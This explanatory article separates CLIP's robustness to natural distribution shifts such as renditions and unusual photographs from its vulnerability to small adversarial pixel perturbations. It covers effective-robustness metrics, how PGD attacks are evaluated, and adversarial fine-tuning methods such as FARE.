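# Average-case robustness to distribution shift mistaken for worst-case adversarial robustness

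## Two tests of the same image classifier

An image classifier's robustness is its ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those in its standard test. Researchers use the word for two measurements. One is the classifier's accuracy on unusual pictures, and the other is its accuracy after an attacker has altered each picture, within a strict limit, in whatever way harms the classifier most. The two results can differ greatly. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports both for one version of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of familiar things. The model identified 87.9% of the pictures correctly before the attack and 0.0% after the attacker changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

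The 87.9% figure covers the whole collection, while the 0.0% under attack covers 1,000 images from it. The difference hardly matters here, because CLIP got none of those 1,000 images right.

CLIP is "more robust" than earlier classifiers in the sense that it handles drawings and unusual photographs better. That doesn't show how it handles pictures someone has altered to fool it, so it is a mistake to treat this kind of robustness as evidence that CLIP resists such attacks.

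### Classifiers and ImageNet

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness) for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes all these numbers and returns a score for each label on a list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Schlarmann and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet-R, so each input had 150,528 numbers. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error on a large set of examples.

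The usual yardstick is ImageNet, or more exactly the part of it that served for a yearly competition from 2010 on. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check them, so that each image carries one of 1,000 labels. The 2012 edition has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep to themselves. Because of that secrecy many researchers do what *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments, and treat the validation images as the test set. Accuracy is the share of those images for which the classifier's top answer matches the label. (The competition itself mainly used a more lenient score, which accepts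 the right label anywhere among the five best guesses.)

### How CLIP classifies without task-specific training

An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns its 1,000 labels from ImageNet's own training images, whereas CLIP learns from images with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. To cover as many visual subjects as they could, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per term.

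CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 matching image-text pairs. For each batch, it computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, between every image and every text. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs.

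To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a {label}." CLIP embeds the image x as φ(x) and the K captions as ψ(t₁), …, ψ(t_K), then picks the label k for which cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)) is largest. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged 80 differently worded captions per label, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the single default wording. Their best version reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, matching the original ResNet-50, which had learned from all of them. The version in the opening comparison takes smaller images and scores 74.9%.

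Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, meaning that the model was not trained on the dataset in question. The term doesn't rule out training on other images of the same things, and CLIP's 400 million captioned training images presumably show most of them.

### Distribution shift

A test set is a sample from a distribution, which here means some way of producing pictures. Distribution shift occurs when someone tests a model on data from a different distribution than its standard test set. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish natural shifts, which use only unmodified images collected in another way, from synthetic shifts, which come from altering existing images.

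ImageNet-R is a natural shift. ImageNet's annotators were told to include only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected the kinds of images those instructions excluded. They searched mainly Flickr with words such as "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo", then had online workers and later graduate students remove the mistakes, leaving 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 that misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of those classes misclassifies 63.9% of the renditions. Its accuracy on the renditions is therefore about 36%, compared with 87.9% for CLIP.

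CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R (87.9%) than on ImageNet (74.9%) does not show that it recognizes drawings better than photographs, because the two tests use different numbers of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 and ImageNet-R has 200, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 partly to avoid nearly indistinguishable pairs. ImageNet-R also measures a shift away from ImageNet, which CLIP never trained on. CLIP's training set of captioned pictures from the open internet very probably contains many cartoons and paintings, so ImageNet-R may differ less from CLIP's training data than from a ResNet-50's.

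ImageNet-C is the common example of a synthetic shift. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it as the whole ImageNet validation set with 19 kinds of corruption applied (noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts), each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are the same for every classifier and aren't selected to hurt the one being tested. Like ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C therefore measures average-case robustness, which is accuracy averaged over inputs from a shifted distribution that nobody chose in order to defeat the model under test.

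Taori and colleagues also count adversarial examples as synthetic shift, because they too are made by altering existing images. This sensibly describes how the images are made, but it puts a fixed blur in the same category as an alteration computed against one particular model. Readers with this category in mind can easily take "robust to distribution shift" to cover both.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

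An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim to withstand adversarial examples means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, and may know every parameter of the model (a white-box attack) or only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs (a black-box attack). The threat model must also limit how the attacker may change the input, because if the attacker could paint a cat over a dog, "cat" would be the correct answer and wouldn't show a flaw in the model.

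For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget ε, the most that any colour value of any pixel may change. Given an image x with correct label y, a changed image z is an adversarial example if the classifier's top answer for z is not y and |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i. In the opening comparison, the attacker had full access to CLIP, aimed for any wrong label and used ε = 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 255.

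Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, explain how the search works. Raising the red value of a single pixel shifts the classifier's scores a little. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate, for all the pixel values at once, which way to change each one to lower the correct label's score. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, brings any value that has exceeded the budget back within it, and repeats. Schlarmann and colleagues ran two such searches of 100 steps each. When the target is CLIP, the captions stay fixed, so the search only has to move the image's embedding until a wrong caption is nearer than the right one.

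The damage comes almost entirely from the pattern of the changes rather than their size. When Veerabadran and colleagues turned an adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the picture, it kept exactly the same magnitude but lost most of its effect on neural networks.

Worst-case or adversarial robustness is accuracy when each input may be replaced by the most damaging variant that the threat model allows. It is much harder to measure than average-case robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that one can often estimate the average case by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and taking the mean. Sampling this way does not find the worst case. If each pixel value may move up or down by zero, one or two levels, most values have five permitted settings, and the number of permitted variants of one 224-by-224 image has about 105,000 digits. In a less extreme example from Carlini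 and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, and a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

Attacks are therefore necessary, but a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, which is why Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, designed for the particular model and defence. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, and CLIP's 0.0% comes from successful attacks.

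### What a change of 2/255 looks like

If a patch of grey has the value 120, a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change it to anything from 118 to 122. Schlarmann and colleagues call changes of this size completely imperceptible, and think a user might notice 4/255 when paying close attention. They did not test this judgement on people, but other work mostly supports it. *GreedyFool* (2020) uses a formula for the smallest visible change around a pixel. The threshold depends on the surrounding brightness and never drops below three levels.

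Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 participants what an altered picture looks like, then gave each of them 50 pictures of birds, some altered and some not. Participants did poorly with the smallest changes, but spotted a majority of the altered pictures from 4/255 upwards and more than 80% at 8/255. They were looking for alterations, so casual viewers would presumably do worse. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a change of 8/255 as roughly the size of a minor edit, such as cropping two pixels and resizing, and as perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images.

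"Imperceptible" is still slightly too strong. In one of the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture and had to pick the one that looked more like a given class, such as "cat", even though the picture might show an omelette. With alterations of two brightness levels, they chose the copy that the attacker had pushed towards that class on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network that wasn't used to make the alterations chose that copy 85.3% of the time. So people do respond very faintly to something in these patterns, but they don't mistake the omelette for a cat.

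### Better on one test, worse on the other

Radford and colleagues call CLIP "much more robust" than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. The section of their paper that supports this claim covers seven natural distribution shifts and distinguishes them from adversarial attacks. But the phrase appears in the introduction without that qualification, so a reader who stops there could think CLIP is more robust in general.

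Which of two models is more robust can depend on the test, because the two kinds of robustness do not always rise together. Schlarmann and colleagues gave CLIP a short round of adversarial training, in which pictures are altered at each step to do the most damage. One resulting model scored 80.2% on ImageNet-R, nearly eight points below the original, and 61.6% after changes of 2/255, where the original had scored zero. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also reports that a hardened CLIP did worse than the standard one on what the paper calls natural adversarial inputs.

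### Four things that "scale" can mean

Like "robustness", "scale" is ambiguous in the claim that scale brings robustness. It can mean more parameters, more training data, more diverse training data, or more computation. Each could be claimed to improve average-case or worst-case robustness, which makes eight possible claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

Results on natural shifts already show that the four have different effects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the error on ImageNet-R was 63.9% for a ResNet-50 and 58.7% for the larger ResNet-152. Pretraining the ResNet-50 on about ten times as much labelled data lowered its error only to 62.8%. Training on a billion Instagram pictures helped, but they note that Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them, so the gain may come more from the content of the pictures than from their number.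 Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models and found that only more diverse training data helped on several natural shifts. Some models trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet contains gained no robustness.

Computation is the hardest of the four to isolate because it tends to rise with the others. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP whose computation varied by a factor of nearly 100. All eight used the same 400 million pairs, so more computation mostly means a bigger network. They also compared CLIP with Visual N-Grams, an earlier zero-shot system. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 11.5% with Visual N-Grams to 76.2% with CLIP, but CLIP used ten times the data, nearly 100 times the computation per prediction, probably more than 1,000 times the training computation, and a type of network that did not exist when the older system came out. Radford and colleagues warn against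 reading this as a direct comparison of methods.

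## Effective robustness and what CLIP gained

A classifier that gets more ordinary photographs right usually gets more unusual ones right too. CLIP's high scores on drawings and odd photographs could therefore just mean that it is a good classifier. It has something earlier models lacked only if it does better on those pictures than an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

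Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted test, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points between the two tests, while the second loses 14. Standard accuracy is a confounder because a generally better model tends to score higher on the shifted test even if the shift hurts it as much as expected.

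Comparing the two drops helps, but the usual size of a drop also changes with accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore estimate what is usual. They write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected result:

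ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet's usual training images without special measures for robustness. They converted each model's acc₁ and acc₂ to logits, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line that predicts the second from the first. They chose the logit scale because it gave the best straight-line fits. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for far more than one from 50% to 51%. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by closely following ImageNet's original process, the line accounts for practically all the variation among the standard models (r² = 1.00 after rounding).

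Suppose the line for some shift is logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6. A model with a standard accuracy of 76% has a logit of ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.153. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.553, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.553)), or about 63.5%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is about 6.5 percentage points.

The same invented line predicts 83.2% for a model at 90%, so the expected drop shrinks from 12.5 points at 76% to 6.8 points at 90%. Relative to this line, the 80%/75% model from the first example would have a ρ of about +6.3 points, and the 90%/76% model about −7.2.

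A high ρ is not enough to make a change to a model worthwhile. Suppose someone modifies a model that scores 76% and 63.5%, and the new version scores 60% and 54%. The line predicts 45.2% for a model at 60%, so the new version has a ρ of 8.8 points even though it is worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ the modified one. In the example, τ is −9.5 points. Adversarially trained models showed a similar pattern on one set of video frames. Their ρ averaged 6.7 points, but τ averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models. Taori and colleagues want both ρ and τ to be positive.

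### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 natural and synthetic settings, collecting about a billion predictions. Besides ImageNetV2, the natural shifts included video frames and ObjectNet, which shows objects in random positions, with varied viewpoints and backgrounds. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the models' drop on ImageNetV2 doesn't simply come from bad labels or images that are impossible to classify.

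Two of the seven natural tests include a small worst-case search. They score a classifier on its worst frame among about 20 neighbouring frames of a video. These frames are ordinary camera recordings, not computed to fool the model.

Most models stayed close to the line. Newer network designs were more accurate, and this explained nearly all of their improvement under shift. Most of the 86 models with a measure intended to increase robustness also gained little or nothing on natural shifts.

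There were exceptions on particular datasets. DeepAugment trains a classifier on images distorted by a deliberately perturbed image-to-image network. Combined with another technique, it reached a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. But DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so a model's ρ on one shift may not carry over to another.

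Extra training data helped more widely, though the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. There, ρ was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, about 1.5 for several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for an EfficientNet that used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. That EfficientNet lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its standard accuracy.

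A ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT-300M had a ρ of −0.23 points, despite learning from 300 times as much data as a standard model. The contrast was sharper on ImageNet-R, where, among models trained with extra data, the best reached 29.1 points and several others were near or below zero.

To isolate the effect of the amount of data, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell as the training set shrank, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125 did not change ρ either. These experiments only cover training sets up to ImageNet's size, and Taori and colleagues allow that more data might begin to help once a model is nearly perfect on the original test.

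### CLIP against a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. (This version takes larger images than the one in the opening comparison, which explains its slightly higher score on ImageNet-R.)

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
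| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered much as ImageNet's were | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Because the two models have the same accuracy on ImageNet, standard accuracy can't explain the differences. The ResNet-101 is also close to the baseline, at least on ImageNetV2, where Taori and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.08 points for a ResNet-101 at 76.2%. CLIP's 5.8-point lead there is therefore almost entirely effective robustness, and is well above the 2.1 points for the ResNet-152 with extra classes. The 74.4-point lead on ImageNet-A is less informative, since that set consists of pictures that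 a model similar to the ResNet-101 got wrong.

Radford and colleagues report that CLIP models shrink the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on seven natural shifts, which are the five in the table and two sets of video frames. The 75% is a reduction in this gap, though it is easily misread as a reduction in errors. On ImageNetV2, the gap falls by about half, from 11.9 points for the ResNet-101 to 6.1 for CLIP, but the error rate falls by only about a sixth, from 35.7% to 29.9%. On ImageNet Sketch, the gap falls by 69%.

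CLIP also lets its user rewrite the labels, an advantage that has little to do with vision. One of the two video sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. To test an ImageNet model on it, researchers count the answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, they can write a caption for "person" instead. When Radford and colleagues replaced the ImageNet labels with each dataset's own class names, CLIP's accuracy rose by 26.9 points on that video set, 8.3 on the other and 2.3 on ObjectNet, and did not change on the remaining four shifts. The average over all seven sets rose by about five points, with no change to the image encoder.

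### Does training on ImageNet cause the gap?

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page introducing the model, compares ImageNet models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only the questions from past years. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score should be a better guide to how it performs on other data.

Radford and colleagues tested this by keeping CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitting a new classifier to its outputs on ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the best models had gained in three years. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.8 points, but accuracy on renditions fell, by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Average accuracy over all seven shifts fell slightly.

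Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, although its accuracy on the shifted pictures barely changed. Effective robustness, ρ, is a model's actual score on those pictures relative to the score expected from its ImageNet accuracy. The expected score is much higher for a model at 85.4% than for one at 76.2%, so ρ falls if the actual score stays the same. The adapted CLIP's improvement on ImageNet did not carry over to the shifted pictures.

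In a further experiment, CLIP adapted with 16 training images per class was about as accurate on ImageNet as the original, but it did worse under distribution shift. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet can therefore reduce its robustness.

This fits the exam comparison, but Radford and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that training on ImageNet causes the gap. CLIP's varied training data or its use of captions could matter too. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) examined 16 image encoders that had learned from six collections of captioned pictures, then trained them further on ImageNet. Their effective robustness fell but remained significant for almost all the collections. Networks of the same designs trained only on ImageNet had none. Since both groups had trained on ImageNet, the difference must come from what the first group had learned beforehand.

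### Five possible causes

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated what made CLIP robust to distribution shift. They considered the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, the captions used in training, the captions used to classify, and the contrastive loss, which is the training rule that pulls matching items together and pushes others apart.

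To test the effect of training with captions, Fang et al. (2022) traced 463,622 ImageNet pictures back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They trained some models on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and others on the same pictures with ordinary ImageNet labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

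The caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below CLIP's 76.2%, so captions might help only in better models. A second experiment partly addresses this possibility by removing the captions from a training set that does produce robustness. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% under shift. Fang and colleagues trained another model on the pictures alone, then gave it labels for the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. They made these labels with a text search, without a language model. The resulting model scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to the YFCC-trained CLIP model's.

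The wording of the captions at test time did not matter either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations, some with random words around the class name. A few raised ρ, but only by making the model much less accurate. Replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing does equally badly on both tests and so shows no drop. Several methods that apply a contrastive loss to ImageNet pictures showed little or no effective robustness.

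Fang and colleagues rule out training-set size as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness by citing earlier experiments, including the one in which Taori and colleagues trained on fractions of ImageNet. They did not run a new test, and the earlier experiments were weak evidence about CLIP, whose training set is some 300 times larger than ImageNet. Later work by Crabbé and colleagues makes the conclusion more convincing, because the robust encoders in their comparison include some trained on about 12 million captioned pictures as well as some trained on about two billion. If quantity were the cause, one would not expect 12 million pictures to produce effective robustness when 300 million JFT images gave a ResNet-101 none on ImageNetV2.

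The remaining explanation is the kinds of pictures in the training set. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use pictures from all over the web without paying people to label them. But "more diverse" only loosely describes how web pictures differ from ImageNet's. The experiments by Fang and colleagues don't show whether training on a wider range of photographs makes a model better at unfamiliar pictures, or whether the web contains pictures like those in the tests.

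### Duplicates and familiar styles

The simplest version of that worry is that CLIP saw the test pictures during training. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of the pictures in 35 test sets. Nine sets had none, and the median overlap was 2.2%. By comparing accuracy with and without the overlapping pictures, they estimated that copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points and never raised one by more than 0.6.

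CLIP's developers could not check how many copies of test pictures their search missed among the 400 million training pictures. ObjectNet avoids this problem because its pictures are newer than CLIP's training set, so CLIP can't have seen them. CLIP still leads the ResNet-101 on ObjectNet by 39.7 points.

A model can also benefit from training on pictures of the same kind as the test pictures, even if none are copies. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigates this using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test pictures from LAION and found that CLIP models trained on the rest still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of that cleaned collection still consisted of drawings, paintings and other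 renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that tells photographs from renditions. They accepted a picture only when the classifier was very confident, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, since some collections of renditions contained photographs and some collections of photographs contained renditions. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of photographs and renditions, keeping the total size the same.

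The model trained only on photographs scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the training photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions more than doubled to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed, at 39.0%. A model trained on a random selection from LAION scored 37.0% on photographs and 39.6% on renditions.

CLIP's large lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch is therefore due in large part to the drawings and paintings in its training data. The photograph-only model could still recognize some renditions, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. But the photograph-only model had much less effective robustness on renditions than a model trained on ordinary LAION data. This pattern held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and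 colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones.

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the photograph-only model had as much effective robustness as one trained on unfiltered LAION, so renditions can't explain the gains on these photographs. This doesn't show that the model had learned to cope with unfamiliar photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted pictures by style, not by viewpoint or background, so their 57 million photographs may well include many chairs lying on their sides. To settle the matter, someone would have to remove those too.

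### The choice of baseline

Effective robustness also depends on which dataset counts as standard. All the results so far use ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2023) also measured accuracy on YFCC-15M and used that as the baseline for the same five natural shifts. With that baseline, none of the models they tested, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

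This can happen without any change in the models or in their scores on unusual pictures. A ResNet-101 reaches 76.2% on ImageNet, where the test pictures are much like those it learned from. CLIP reaches the same accuracy without training specifically for that test, which suggests that CLIP is the better classifier overall. Its advantage on sketches and odd viewpoints then looks less surprising. Matching the two models on another dataset removes the ResNet's advantage of having trained on similar pictures, and the difference in ρ can shrink or vanish.

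YFCC isn't a neutral standard, however. Radford and colleagues say that CLIP's training data includes a filtered part of YFCC100M, the larger collection from which YFCC-15M comes, so with YFCC as the standard, CLIP may be the model measured on familiar data. The result shows that "more robust than its accuracy predicts" is incomplete without the name of the dataset used to measure accuracy, not that CLIP's robustness was an illusion. The differences in the table above don't depend on the choice of that dataset, because they are plain differences in accuracy.

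### What scale can mean here

"Scale improved robustness" has at least two defensible meanings for unusual pictures. The first is that larger models and larger training sets give higher accuracy on both unusual and ordinary pictures. On the invented line from earlier, a model that improves from 76% to 90% on the standard test also improves from 63.5% to 83.2% on the shifted one. This gain of nearly 20 points is useful, but the model's effective robustness, ρ, stays at zero because the model stays on the line. Fang and colleagues note that the size of CLIP's networks fits this pattern, because Radford and colleagues had found that it did not affect effective robustness.

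The second meaning is that collecting pictures at web scale brings in kinds of pictures that ImageNet lacks. This does raise ρ, at least with ImageNet as the standard. The increase comes from what the new pictures show, so a developer should not expect the same benefit from adding another 300 million pictures of the kinds already in the training set, or on a test whose pictures resemble nothing in that set.

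CLIP's results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are a good example of that last case. CLIP scores 88%, while people score 99.75%. Even logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods, does better than CLIP. Radford and colleagues searched the 400 million training pictures for anything similar to these digits and found almost nothing. They think CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and mostly avoids it by training on so many kinds of pictures that few will be new to it.

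## What happens to CLIP when an attacker chooses the input

CLIP handles sketches and odd photographs well largely because its training data contained similar pictures. An attacker can still fool it by taking an ordinary photograph that it classifies correctly and computing a nearly identical version that it classifies wrongly. Collecting more pictures from the web would rarely turn up such an image, because the attacker makes it for one particular model.

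### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy measures worst-case robustness under a stated threat model. For n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a budget of ε per colour value, it is

RA(f, ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min { 1[f(z) = yᵢ] : z within ε of xᵢ }

The term 1[f(z) = yᵢ] is 1 if the classifier f gives the right answer for the variant z, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over all permitted variants, an image counts as wrong if f misclassifies even one of them. The unaltered image is a permitted variant, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

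Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 images right and an attack causes it to misclassify 650 of those, the success rate is 92.9% and the robust accuracy is 5%.

### How an attack searches

The standard attack is the stepwise search described earlier, called projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's preference for the correct label weakens. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, write one step of it as

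xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each colour value in the image, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a nonzero entry moves up or down by α, the step size. The projection Π then moves any value that is outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

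Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 4/255 and the step size is 1/255. If its gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124. A fifth step would take it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. PGD recalculates the gradient at each step because the other values have changed too, and the best direction for this one may have reversed. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses this budget and step size for ten steps, starting from a random point within the budget.

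PGD can miss a damaging variant, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Adding a second attack, while keeping every success of the first, can lower the measurement but never raise it.

A weak attack can make CLIP look more robust than it is. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) attacked ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, with a budget of 8/255. An attack with a single gradient step reduced its accuracy to 10.2%, while one with repeated smaller steps reduced it to 0%. Any measured accuracy above 0% might therefore fall further under a stronger attack.

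### CLIP before and after adversarial training

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the larger ViT-L/14 version on 13 datasets besides ImageNet, including cars, flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures. Its average accuracy was 73.1% without an attack and 0.0% under an attack at 2/255.

High accuracy on a task did not protect CLIP from attack. On STL-10, which has ten everyday categories, its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0%. It also scored 0.0% on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attack steers each answer to a wrong one, whereas heavy noise might just make the answers random.

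CLIP's confidence is no warning of an attack either. Lu and colleagues found that CLIP was often more confident in its answers on altered pictures than on the originals, and that this could happen with changes of 1/255.

Adversarial training, or training on attacked pictures, repairs part of the damage. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with an already trained CLIP. An existing method called TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels and pulls each altered picture towards the right caption. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. For each picture x, it minimises

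max { ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² : z within ε of x }

where φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ the one in training. In words, even the most damaging variant should get nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean picture. This also keeps the new encoder compatible with systems built around the old one.

| Image encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
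| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

These are averages over the 13 datasets. The fine-tuning went through ImageNet's training images twice, with ten attack steps per image, and used about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The original training had processed 400 million image-text pairs 32 times without producing any measurable robustness at these attack budgets, so it seems unlikely that more training of the same kind would have made CLIP robust.

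The loss of ordinary accuracy varies by dataset. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 3.3 points on STL-10, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. TeCoA at 2/255 was more accurate than the original CLIP on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, but lost nearly 28 points on cars. Accuracy under attack, at 45.9%, is also still far below 73.1%, even though Schlarmann and colleagues consider the changes to the pictures invisible.

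On at least one task, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used image encoders to predict which of two pictures people would consider more similar to a third. A ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on public web data was right 85.1% of the time, and 0.0% after an attack of 4/255 on the third picture. After fine-tuning with FARE, the figures were 91.1% and 71.8%. The weakness is not peculiar to training with captions. DINO, an encoder that learns from pictures alone, fell from 90.2% to 1.1% under attack, and fine-tuning raised these scores to 90.9% and 72.2%.

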